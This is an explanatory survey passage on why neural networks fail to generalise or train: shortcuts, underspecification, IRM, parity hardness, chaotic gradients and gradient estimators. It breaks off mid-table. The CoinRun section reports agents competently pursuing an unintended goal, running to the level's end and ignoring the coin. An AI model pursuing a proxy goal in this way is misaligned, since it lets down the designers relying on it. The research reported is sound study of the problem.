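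Four standard image networks learned to classify the combined images of digits and vehicles perfectly. When the researchers replaced the digits with random ones and left the photographs unchanged, the networks did no better than chance. Replacing the photographs instead, with the digits unchanged, made almost no difference. The networks had ignored the vehicles, so they would, with full confidence, classify a truck under a 0 as a car.

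One likely reason is that the digits are quick to learn. Once a network uses them to bring the loss close to zero, little gradient remains for learning about vehicles.

That explanation is incomplete, however, because Shah and colleagues found the same preference even when the simple feature was less accurate. They made synthetic data with one simple feature that could predict 95% of the labels and many complex ones that could each predict all of them. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with it. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% test accuracy, but those trained with it ignored the complex features and reached about 95%. The training accuracy of these networks was above 98%, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples whose labels the simple feature could not predict. Averaging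 several networks did not remove the bias, and neither did adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs to the training examples.

Real images rarely divide so neatly into two halves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence for an extreme simplicity bias comes from partly artificial datasets, because there is no general definition of a feature. It is therefore uncertain how strong the bias is in ordinary training. The bias can still do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a network can do worse on one group of examples than on another because that group is more complex for the network, even with equal numbers of both. Goldblum and colleagues credit the same kind of preference for simplicity with networks'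 ability to generalise at all.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference.

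For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two pairs of values fit the early case counts equally well. But in the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. When the researchers fitted such a model by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined which solution they got.

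They then tested whether large image networks have the same problem. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on the ordinary test barely varied between copies, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did little to predict how well it would do on the altered images.

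The differences between the copies are much smaller than the drop in accuracy that they all share. A copy two standard deviations above the average would still classify only about 25% of the pixelated images correctly. Underspecification explains why equally good models diverge, but most of the lost accuracy here must have causes common to all 50 copies.

Pretraining on more data reduced the drop in accuracy, but accuracy still varied between runs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger network 30 times after it had been pretrained on about 300 million images. The 30 resulting networks averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated images. The standard deviation was 0.8 points on those images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

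Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, identical except for the random seed used in fine-tuning, performed similarly on images from the four types of camera in their training data. They differed more on images from a fifth type. For two of the networks, the relation between predicted and actual risk was nearly the same on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth. A hospital with the fifth type could not have chosen between these two by testing them on images from the familiar cameras.

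D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour that the application needs, such as equal accuracy across cameras. A stress test can only find problems that someone thought to test for. Building more knowledge into training can complement these tests by reducing the number of models that fit equally well. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) explores this for prostate cancer, using clinicians' experience to guide models when several predictors fit the data equally well.

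### A competent agent with the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, the training data can leave open what the reward was for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent (the program that plays) starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Collecting the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

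The agent learned to reliably reach the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Getting the coin and moving right had earned the same reward in every training level, and moving right appears to have been easier to learn.

The score in such a test can be misleading, because an agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have collected it in 55.50%.

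Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts competently towards something other than the intended goal. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or moves aimlessly. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. The "goal" is a description of the agent's behaviour, and several descriptions may fit. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable to check whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

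In another experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. Then, given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it picked the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

More varied training levels can resolve the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the CoinRun levels greatly reduced the failure. Going to the coin also works in the other 98%, so the rare levels did not conflict with the common ones, unlike rare cases that need a different value of a shared weight. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents coped with coins anywhere in the level if the training coins had appeared throughout its last 20%. Mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner,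 and it kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

### Looking for features that hold everywhere

If the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals or countries, shortcuts might be recognisable because their relation to the answer varies. Suppose that two countries each have equal numbers of camels and cows, and that 90% of camels and 10% of cows stand on sand in the first, but 70% and 30% in the second. An animal on sand is then 9 times as likely to be a camel as a cow in the first country, but only about 2.3 times as likely in the second. No single weight for sand is best in both countries, whereas a hump is equally strong evidence of a camel everywhere.

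Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2019, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe it as follows. The lower part of the network computes features, and a final layer turns them into an answer. Training minimises the average loss over the environments, under the condition that the same final layer is the best possible one in each of them. Because this condition is hard to enforce exactly, the practical version adds a penalty:

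average over environments of [loss + c × (length of the loss gradient for the final layer)²]

This gradient is zero at the best final layer for an environment, so a large c pushes the network towards features for which the same final layer is best in every environment.

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed when IRM works. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the answer, while the relation of others, the environmental features, varies between environments. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right solution only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some combination of environmental features can have the same relation to the answer in every training environment, and so meet IRM's condition. A predictor that uses only environmental features can then have a lower training loss than the intended one, even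 with unlimited examples. In photographs, the background alone has far more features than any dataset has environments.

For non-linear networks, they proved that a predictor exists that almost perfectly satisfies the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the intended one on the training distribution. In environments that differ enough, it behaves like an ordinarily trained network on nearly all inputs. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the answer there, its accuracy is close to zero. Training computes the penalty only at training inputs, so the network can behave differently far from them. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent will find such a predictor. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the practical form of IRM can also fail on very simple problems, including ones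 modelled on the examples that had motivated IRM, and can generalise worse than ordinary training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared IRM and seven other specialised methods with ordinary training on data pooled from the training domains. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets of real and synthetic images, each with several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all of a dataset's domains but one, tested on the one left out, and gave every method the same number of attempts to find good settings. After 45,900 training runs, carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods overall.

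Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, with 85.7% accuracy against 84.5% on the dataset that includes paintings and sketches. These comparisons are less fair, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier work did. Ordinary training still did not solve the problem. On the same dataset, its accuracy was 97.8% on unseen photographs but only 79.1% on unseen sketches.

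Recent work still treats this result as the standard to beat. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls it pivotal and cites it as the reason for a similar comparison of systems that combine several types of data. *PAPT++* (2026) compares ordinary training with eight specialised methods from 2016 to 2021 on test images at five levels of difficulty. Ordinary training averages 68.9%, and the others range from 68.6% to 69.2%. All of them lose about 16 percentage points between the easiest and the hardest level. However, the paper is about training on a single domain, which leaves methods designed to compare domains with little to compare, and the eight methods do not represent the newest.

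Other researchers have studied the training data rather than the training method. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) introduces the domain shattering dimension, a measure used to characterise how many training domains a learner needs. Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the diversity of the training data matters alongside model design and dataset size. The kind of diversity also matters. The agent in the 2023 follow-up trained on 100,000 different CoinRun levels, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every one, so the levels contained no evidence about which goal was intended.

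## Which problems defeat gradient descent even when data are plentiful?

Gradient descent can fail even when the data determine the right answer. A network can learn a function only if some setting of its weights produces the function, the examples rule out the alternatives, and gradient descent reaches the right setting from the initial weights. In the parity problem, a small network can represent the answer and a few dozen examples can determine it, but gradient descent often cannot find it.

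In a parity problem, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the positions is odd or even. If the hidden positions are 1 and 3, for example, the answer for 110 is odd and the answer for 111 is even. The learner sees strings with their answers and has to work out which positions matter.

Ordinary algebra solves this quickly. Let v₁ be 1 if position 1 is in the hidden subset and 0 if it is not, and likewise for v₂ and v₃. Each example is then an equation in which only odd and even matter, so that 1 + 1 = 0:

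- 110 is odd: v₁ + v₂ = 1
- 011 is odd: v₂ + v₃ = 1
- 111 is even: v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Adding the equations for 110 and 111 cancels v₁ and v₂ and leaves v₃ = 1. The equation for 011 then gives v₂ = 0, and the one for 110 gives v₁ = 1. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs only slightly more random examples than there are bits. With 30 bits, there are about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) possible subsets, and 40 random examples identify the right one with more than 99.9% probability.

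### Why the gradient carries almost no information

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah showed in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the gradient in a parity problem hardly depends on the hidden subset. Their argument uses the fact that any two different parities are uncorrelated if odd is written as −1 and even as +1. The two parities agree on exactly half of all inputs because some position belongs to only one of the two subsets, and flipping the bit there changes only one of the answers.

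Let h(x) be the right answer for the input x, f(x) the network's output, and s(x) the rate at which that output changes with one particular weight. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for that weight is

average of f(x)s(x) − average of h(x)s(x)

where both averages run over all inputs. Only the average of h(x)s(x) depends on the hidden subset. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions, so a version of Pythagoras's theorem applies: the squares of this average, added up over all possible targets h, cannot exceed the average of s(x)². With |H| possible targets, the typical square is therefore at most 1/|H| of the average of s(x)². Adding up over all the weights gives

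variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/|H|

where G² is the total, over all weights, of the averages of s(x)².

For 30 bits, the variance is at most about one part in a billion of G². The part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has a typical length of at most the square root of that, about G/33,000. A training program estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, and chance variation between batches adds an error of roughly G/√B. With 1,000 examples, this error is about 1,000 times as large as the part that depends on the target. Making the two equal would take a batch of about a billion examples.

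The bound holds for any differentiable network at any fixed setting of its weights, so it also applies to deeper and wider networks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on random parities of d bits. That is more than enough units to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of updates fell as d grew, and around d = 30 the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. They also cite a similar bound for functions that oscillate rapidly along an unknown direction, such as a high-frequency wave in a space with many dimensions.

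An exact gradient would still differ slightly between targets, so proofs that gradient descent fails on parity also assume that each gradient contains a small error. Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that one earlier proof holds only for errors chosen to mislead the learner. They extended the result to finite training sets, under a similar assumption. Their guarantee of failure becomes stronger as the number of examples grows. In a small sample, different parities correlate slightly by chance, which leaves some information in the gradient, but these correlations shrink as the sample grows.

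Gradient descent can also be impractically slow even when the gradient carries information. Suppose the loss is 500u² + ½v² for two weights u and v. Any step size above 0.002 makes u overshoot further with every update, and with a step size of 0.001, halving v takes about 700 updates. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 1,000, is called the condition number.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that gradient descent struggles badly with a simple task, recovering the bends of a jagged curve from its values at n = 100 points. A single layer of weights can do this exactly, and the loss has no poor local minima. But the condition number grows at least as fast as n^3.5, so doubling the number of points multiplies it by 11 or more. Visible errors remained at the bends even after long training. Using one small filter at every point reduced the growth to n^3. Rescaling the filter's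 inputs as well brought the condition number close to 1, and training soon gave very accurate results.

### Learning from averages

The parity argument applies to more than neural networks. In the statistical query model, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, a learner has access to averages over the data but not to individual examples. It can query the average of any quantity, such as how often bit 7 is one when the answer is odd, and receives the result with a small error. Each component of a gradient is an average of this kind, so lower bounds in this model also limit training with approximate gradients.

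For parity, a natural query is how well a guessed subset of the bits predicts the answer. Unless the guess is exactly right, it predicts no better than chance. A guess with nine of ten hidden positions correct is no more accurate than one with none, so the learner cannot improve its guess step by step. As a result, a learner needs on the order of n^k noisy queries to find k hidden positions among n bits, although about k log n examples contain enough information to identify them (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*).

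| Hidden subset | Possible subsets | Fewest examples that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 bits | 19,600 | 15 |
| 4 of 30 bits | 27,405 | 15 |
| Any subset of 30 bits | 1.07 billion | 30 |
| 10 of 100 bits | 17 trillion | 44 |

The last column follows because each example has only two possible answers and so can at best halve the number of remaining subsets.

Gaussian elimination is not subject to the bound because it combines individual examples instead of averaging over them. Combining them also makes it fragile, since a wrong answer in the data produces a false equation and elimination carries the error into the others. According to Barak and colleagues, computer scientists believe that if even a very small share of the answers are wrong, every algorithm needs about n^k steps to learn a sparse parity, which is one with few hidden positions. Several cryptographic schemes rely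 on this difficulty. So with noisy data, the difficulty probably lies in the problem itself, and a different training method would not remove it.

### Slow progress behind a flat loss curve

The n^k bound allows gradient descent to succeed when k is small. Barak and colleagues trained 15 types of network on parities with k = 2, 3 or 4 hidden positions among n = 10, 20 or 30 bits. They used stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from one example or a small batch. For every combination of settings they tried, at least 20% of runs solved the problem perfectly within 100,000 updates with at least one step size. In most runs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

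Other observations rule out the possibility that the network stumbles on the solution by chance, although a random search would produce similar curves. In one experiment, none of a million runs succeeded almost immediately, whereas some would have if the search were random. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and little on which examples the network received. Widening the network beyond a certain point did not shorten the search, although a random search could have used the extra width to try more subsets at once.

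Barak and colleagues traced the success to a small difference in the gradient at the start of training. Suppose a single ReLU unit has weights that all start at 1, each bit is −1 or +1, and the answer is the product of 4 bits out of 31. The unit is active when most bits are +1, so its activation depends on a majority vote. If the loss rewards agreement between output and answer, the gradient for a given bit measures how strongly this vote correlates with the answer multiplied by that bit. Multiplying by one of the four relevant bits cancels it and leaves a product of three bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit gives a product of five. The majority vote correlates more strongly with a product of three bits than with a product of five, so the gradient is about 0.0025 for each relevant bit and 0.0003 for each of the others.

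Repeated updates amplify the difference, but the loss stays almost flat because knowing only some of the four bits does not help predict the answer. The researchers could see the progress by tracking how far the weights had moved from where they started. They proved that, in an idealised network, the error stays at 49% or higher for almost all of the training time before the network succeeds. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped learning.

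This is consistent with the failure at 30 bits in the earlier experiment, because a random subset of the 30 bits usually contains about half of them, and there are 155 million subsets of exactly 15, compared with 27,405 of four. Even for small k, the number of updates in these experiments grew roughly as n^k, and faster for larger n.

In principle, stochastic gradient descent can learn parity. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that it can train a network of moderate size to learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Each update in their proof uses a single example, so the gradient is not an average over the data and the statistical query bound does not apply. The proof needs starting weights specially constructed to make the training updates imitate the steps of the efficient algorithm, though these weights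 don't depend on the hidden subset. Abbe and Sandon also show that with large batches and some noise in the gradient, learning parity fails from any starting weights.

So backpropagation can learn parity under some conditions. But ordinary training starts from random weights, and anyone who knew an efficient algorithm could run it directly. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to use backpropagation instead, and present the result as a limit on what negative theorems can prove.

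### When easy parts lead to hard ones

Many functions of several bits are much easier to learn than a parity, because part of the answer depends on fewer bits. With bits written as −1 or +1, compare two targets:

y = x₁x₂x₃x₄

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The single product and the sum both involve the same four bits, which the learner has to find among, say, 100. With the single product, no group of fewer than four bits correlates with the answer, so the learner may have to test all 3.9 million groups of four. With the sum, x₁ correlates with the answer on its own. The learner can then pair x₁ with each of the other 99 bits, and only the pair with x₂ correlates with the answer. It can find x₃ and x₄ the same way, with at most 394 tests in total.

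Theorists call the second kind of function a staircase. They measure the difficulty of functions like these by leap complexity, the largest number of new bits the learner must find at once when it takes the terms in the best order. The sum above has a leap of 1 and the single product a leap of 4. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 3, because after finding x₁, the learner must pick out the other three bits together from 156,849 possible groups. By the same counting as for sparse parities, a learner that relies on averages needs about n^L queries for a leap of L among n bits, so the size of the leap matters far more than the total number of relevant bits.

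This may explain why gradient descent works on so many practical tasks despite the results on parity. A network that recognises fur or wheels does better than chance at naming the object in a photograph, and it can build on those features. Nobody has established how common large leaps are in practice. Barak and colleagues leave open how much tasks such as language processing and programming involve parity-like searches.

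### Supervising the intermediate steps

People can also supply the missing intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated this with images of single straight lines, each sloping up or down. The network received k images at once and had to classify the number of downward lines as odd or even. One part of the network scored each image, and another combined the scores.

When trained only on the final answer, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 updates. When it also received the correct slope of each image during training, it reached a good solution in 2,500 updates for every number of images tested. Both parts of the task were easy on their own, but when the final answer was the only training signal, the gradient for the part that scored the images was almost entirely noise once there were three or more.

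Kim and Suzuki studied the same effect in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A language model can write out intermediate results before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Their network computes a parity of 32 hidden bits among 64 in 31 steps, each combining a pair of values. It first combines the 32 bits into 16 two-bit parities, then those into 8 four-bit parities, and so on until one value remains.

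There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 bits out of 64. But when the parity is computed in steps, each step depends on only two earlier values, and even for the last step there are only 4,371 possible pairs. If training includes the correct result of every step, the gradient points clearly to the right pair. This is because, with values written as −1 or +1, the product of the two right values and the step's result is +1 in every example, while for a wrong pair the product averages close to zero. Kim and Suzuki proved that a single gradient update is then enough to learn the whole parity, given somewhat more than d² examples of d bits.

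They also compared four training methods, using 100,000 examples:

| Training method | Result for 32 hidden bits out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | No progress; loss stuck at the level of a constant output of 0 |
| Correct result for every step, but each step builds on the network's own earlier results | Some steps improve, the final answer never does, and training becomes unstable |
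| Correct result for every step, and each step builds on the correct earlier results | Solved |
| As in the second row, but with later steps switched off until the earlier ones work | Solved |

The failure in the second row shows that labels for the steps are not always enough. While the network still gets the early steps wrong, it learns the later ones from meaningless inputs, and errors accumulate along the chain. Teacher forcing prevents this by giving the network the correct earlier results during training.

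The experiment uses a very simplified transformer with one layer, attention that depends only on position, and a built-in function that turns the average of two bits into their parity. A theoretical paper, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for parities that use every bit of the input. It derives a favourable learning bound with a chain of thought and a much worse one without. Such a parity has no hidden subset to search for, so the number of possible targets cannot explain why it is difficult to learn. The paper cites earlier work that attributes the difficulty to a very steep loss landscape in transformers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn this parity.

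Someone can write down the 31 intermediate results only if they know which bits matter, and that was the unknown in the original problem. Supervising the steps therefore moves the search from gradient descent to whoever provides the examples. This is easy for long multiplication or school algebra, because people know the steps and have written out many worked solutions. It doesn't help when nobody knows the intermediate results. A model can try to find the steps itself, but if it is rewarded only for a correct final answer, it may never receive a reward.

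### Problems that no algorithm can learn reliably

Gradient descent struggles to learn parity, even though algebra solves it easily. In *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) looked for problems that no algorithm can solve, even with unlimited data. They studied dynamical systems, in which a fixed but unknown rule F turns the current state x into the next state F(x). The data are pairs of states, x and F(x), measured to any desired precision.

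The learner in their results does not have to predict the next state. Its task is to find the system's long-term patterns of growth, decay and oscillation. If a cup of coffee loses a tenth of its excess heat every minute, for example, then the quantity "temperature above that of the room" is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. In general, the learner looks for measurements g and numbers λ such that

g(F(x)) ≈ λ g(x)

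for the states x. Complex values of λ describe oscillations. Replacing a measurement g(x) by its value one step later, g(F(x)), is a linear operation even when F is not, and mathematicians call it the Koopman operator. The values of λ for which the approximation can be made as close as desired form part of the operator's spectrum.

Colbrook and colleagues proved that for some classes of system, no sequence of algorithms converges to the right spectrum for every member as the data grow. One such class contains the continuous, reversible rules on a disk that preserve area, and another contains smooth, reversible rules on the interval from 0 to 1. The result holds for every type of algorithm and computer. Even a randomised method cannot converge with a probability above 50% for every system in the class.

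For the disk, the proof constructs a system for which a given algorithm never settles on the correct spectrum. The algorithm can use only finitely many measurements before giving an output. Suppose that this output is close to the correct spectrum for some system. The proof then changes the system's rule between the measured points, so that all the measurements stay the same but the spectrum becomes very different. If the algorithm collects more data and moves to the new spectrum, another change in a smaller region makes that answer wrong too. As the changes shrink, the systems converge to a single well-defined system, on which the algorithm's output switches back and forth forever. By contrast, one more example is enough to tell doubling from squaring.

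Despite the theorem, an algorithm designed for one particular system may still learn that system. Extra knowledge can also make the whole problem solvable. Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that converges, with error bounds, if the system preserves volume and the algorithm is given a limit on how far apart nearby states can move in one step. With this limit, each measurement also constrains the rule at nearby points, which leaves less room for undetected changes.

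Without one or both of these conditions, learning is still possible in a weaker sense, but the algorithm must take several kinds of data to infinity in a fixed order. For example, it might need unlimited observations of a fixed set of quantities before that set can grow. Two such limits are enough if one condition is missing, and three if both are. In practice data are always finite, and there is no general rule for how many observations are enough before adding another quantity. When the University of Cambridge announced the paper's publication in *Nature Communications* in 2026, it called the affected problems essentially "unsolvable". That is a stronger claim than the theorem, which rules out guaranteed convergence in a single limit.

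The announcement also says the same instability may explain why chatbots make up facts. The paper raises this as a possibility, on the grounds that a language model produces text one step at a time and small changes in a prompt can lead to very different outputs. It contains no proofs or experiments about language models.

The researchers tested the method on Arctic sea ice, using monthly satellite data from 1979 onwards. They kept only the patterns whose computed error bounds were small and used them to forecast which areas would be open water. For forecasts more than one month ahead, the method was more accurate over 2012–2020 than both IceNet, a deep network with 44 million weights, and a leading physics-based model. The method had about 260,000 parameters and trained in under a second on a laptop.

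## What happens when part of a system cannot be differentiated?

In the parity problem, every step had a derivative, but the gradient carried almost no information. In many other systems, people can measure how good an outcome is but cannot compute how that measure would change with the weights. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of the steps between a weight and the loss, so one step without a usable slope prevents a useful gradient from passing through it to earlier weights.

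The simplest such step is a discrete choice. A language model that picks its next word will pick the same word after almost any tiny change to its weights, until a change makes it switch to a different one. The slope of the outcome is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. External programs also cause this problem. If a model writes code and a test suite returns "pass" or "fail", nobody can differentiate that result with respect to the code. In the physical world, engineers can measure how far a robot walked, but they have to run it again to find out how a different network weight would have changed the distance.

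Human judgements have no derivative either, but developers can collect them first and then train on them as ordinary data. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a person compares two responses to the same prompt. The loss, as *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) gives it, is the average of

−log σ( β log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] )

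Here π(y_w) and π(y_l) are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected response, π_ref denotes the corresponding probabilities under a fixed reference model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. If the model starts as a copy of the reference, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.626. Every term varies smoothly with the weights because both texts are fixed. The drawback is that the judgements cover only those texts, not the ones the model will write after training.

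### Vanishing, exploding and chaotic gradients

A system can have a derivative at every step and still produce a useless gradient. A simulated robot or a recurrent network repeats similar steps many times, and the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each derivative is 1.1, the product over 100 steps is about 13,800, and one update can change the weights far too much. If each is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and the early steps have almost no influence on the update. Researchers call these problems exploding and vanishing gradients.

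With many variables, each step has a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, instead of a single number. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions, take the place of the 1.1 or the 0.9. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) examined chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start grow into large ones later. The experiment used a simulated walking robot called Ant, controlled by a small neural network. Over a few steps, the loss changed smoothly with the network's weights, but as the number of steps increased, it became extremely jagged and the variance of the gradient grew exponentially.

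One of their illustrations needs only a single variable:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(xw/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

This is a wide bowl with ripples on it, and w sets how tightly packed the ripples are. At x = 5, the bowl has a slope of 0.1. With w = 100, the ripples have slopes of up to 3.2 in either direction, so the exact local slope is a poor guide to which way the bottom lies. Averaging the slopes at random nearby points recovers the bowl's slope, but it takes about 500 points to bring the typical error down to the size of that slope, and about 50,000 with w = 1,000. An estimate based on the heights of nearby points doesn't have this problem, because the ripples are 0.1 high whatever w is.

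Metz and colleagues tried to train the robot by backpropagating through 400 simulation steps, but this failed completely despite an extensive search for good settings. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, did not help at any setting they tried. Truncation, which cuts the chain of derivatives into shorter pieces, produced a walking robot only when the length of the pieces fell within a narrow range. With shorter pieces, the robot typically learned to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet, and with longer ones it learned nothing useful. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that does not differentiate the simulator, easily beat all these attempts.

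Whether gradients explode depends on the system and on where training starts. When the researchers multiplied the controller's initial weights by 0.01, the largest eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradient stopped exploding. Network designers can also choose a structure that keeps gradients more stable. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, avoids much of the exponential growth and shrinkage, but it can no longer model chaotic relationships. Designers have less freedom to change a physics simulator, because it has to reproduce the physics.

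### REINFORCE, and what reinforcement learning differentiates

The score-function estimator, which most people know as REINFORCE, obtains a gradient without differentiating the outcome. It requires the network to choose at random, with probabilities that depend smoothly on its weights. Let π(a) be the probability of action a and R(a) the reward for it. The expected reward is the sum of π(a)R(a) over all actions. The reward for a given action is just a measured number, so only π(a) changes with the weights. And because the slope of π(a) equals π(a) times the slope of log π(a),

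slope of the expected reward = average of R(a) × slope of log π(a)

where the average runs over actions drawn from the network's own probabilities. In practice:

1. The network computes a probability for each action.
2. The program draws one action at random and carries it out.
3. Someone or something measures the reward.
4. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the log-probability of that action, and the program multiplies it by the reward and updates the weights.

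As step 4 shows, reinforcement learning backpropagates through the network but not through the world, contrary to the common belief that it does without backpropagation. GRPO, a widely used method for training language models on problems with checkable answers, works the same way. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, then computes each response's weight by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of eight responses is correct, it gets a weight of about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. GRPO then uses backpropagation to raise or lower the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) according to the weight of its response. Backpropagation doesn't pass through the program that checks the answers, so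 that program need not be differentiable.

Gradient estimates based on sampled actions can have high variance. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being chosen and earns a reward of 1, while every other action earns 0. If the probability is the standard S-shaped function of a single weight, the true slope of the expected reward is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. But on average, 99 samples in 100 have zero reward and give no update, and the other gives an update 100 times too large. The estimates average out to the true slope, but getting within about 10% of it takes roughly 9,900 samples. A batch of 100 contains no success 37% of the time, and a group of eight contains none 92% of the time.

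Subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce the variance without changing the average update. If two equally likely actions earn 10 and 11, the raw updates are −5 and +5.5, which average to the true slope of 0.25 but vary far more than that. After subtracting 10.5 from both rewards, either action gives an update of exactly 0.25. A baseline hardly helps with the 1% action, because its successes are too rare. Long sequences add another problem. When a thousand-token response receives one reward, GRPO gives every token the same credit, including those that had nothing to do with the result.

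### Pretending that a hard choice is smooth

When the discrete step is inside the network and everything after it is differentiable, designers can invent a slope for it. The straight-through estimator runs the discrete step normally in the forward pass but treats its slope as 1 in the backward pass. Suppose a unit outputs h = 1 if its input a is positive and h = 0 otherwise, and the loss is 2h². At a = 0.3, the loss is 2 and its true slope with respect to a is zero. Its slope with respect to h is 4, which the estimator passes to a unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves a to −0.1, which switches the unit off and reduces the loss to 0.

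The invented slope makes the gradient estimate biased, so averaging more samples doesn't remove the error. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, notes that the estimate has the right sign for a single layer but not necessarily through several. Even for a single unit, the sign can be wrong if the loss is curved. Suppose a unit outputs 0 or 1 and the loss is (h − 0.6)². The better output is 1, but the slope at 1 is positive, so the estimator pushes the unit towards 0. At 0 the slope is negative, so the estimator pushes it back towards 1.

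In many applications the bias does little harm. *MuProp* (2015) reports that the straight-through estimator works well in practice, although an unbiased alternative clearly beat it on some tasks. The bias did more harm in *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), a study of networks whose units switch on and off at random. Test accuracy levelled off below about 93% when the hidden layer used the straight-through estimator, but exceeded 98% when the hidden layer used a different estimator and only the output layer used straight-through.

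For a choice among several options, *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) replaces the choice with a mixture. Adding a suitable kind of random noise to the logarithm of each probability and picking the largest result draws an option with exactly the right probabilities. Gumbel-softmax adds the same noise, but divides each result by a temperature τ, exponentiates it, and scales the outcomes to add up to 1. If the noisy values for three options are 1, 0.5 and 0, the mixtures are:

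| Temperature τ | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
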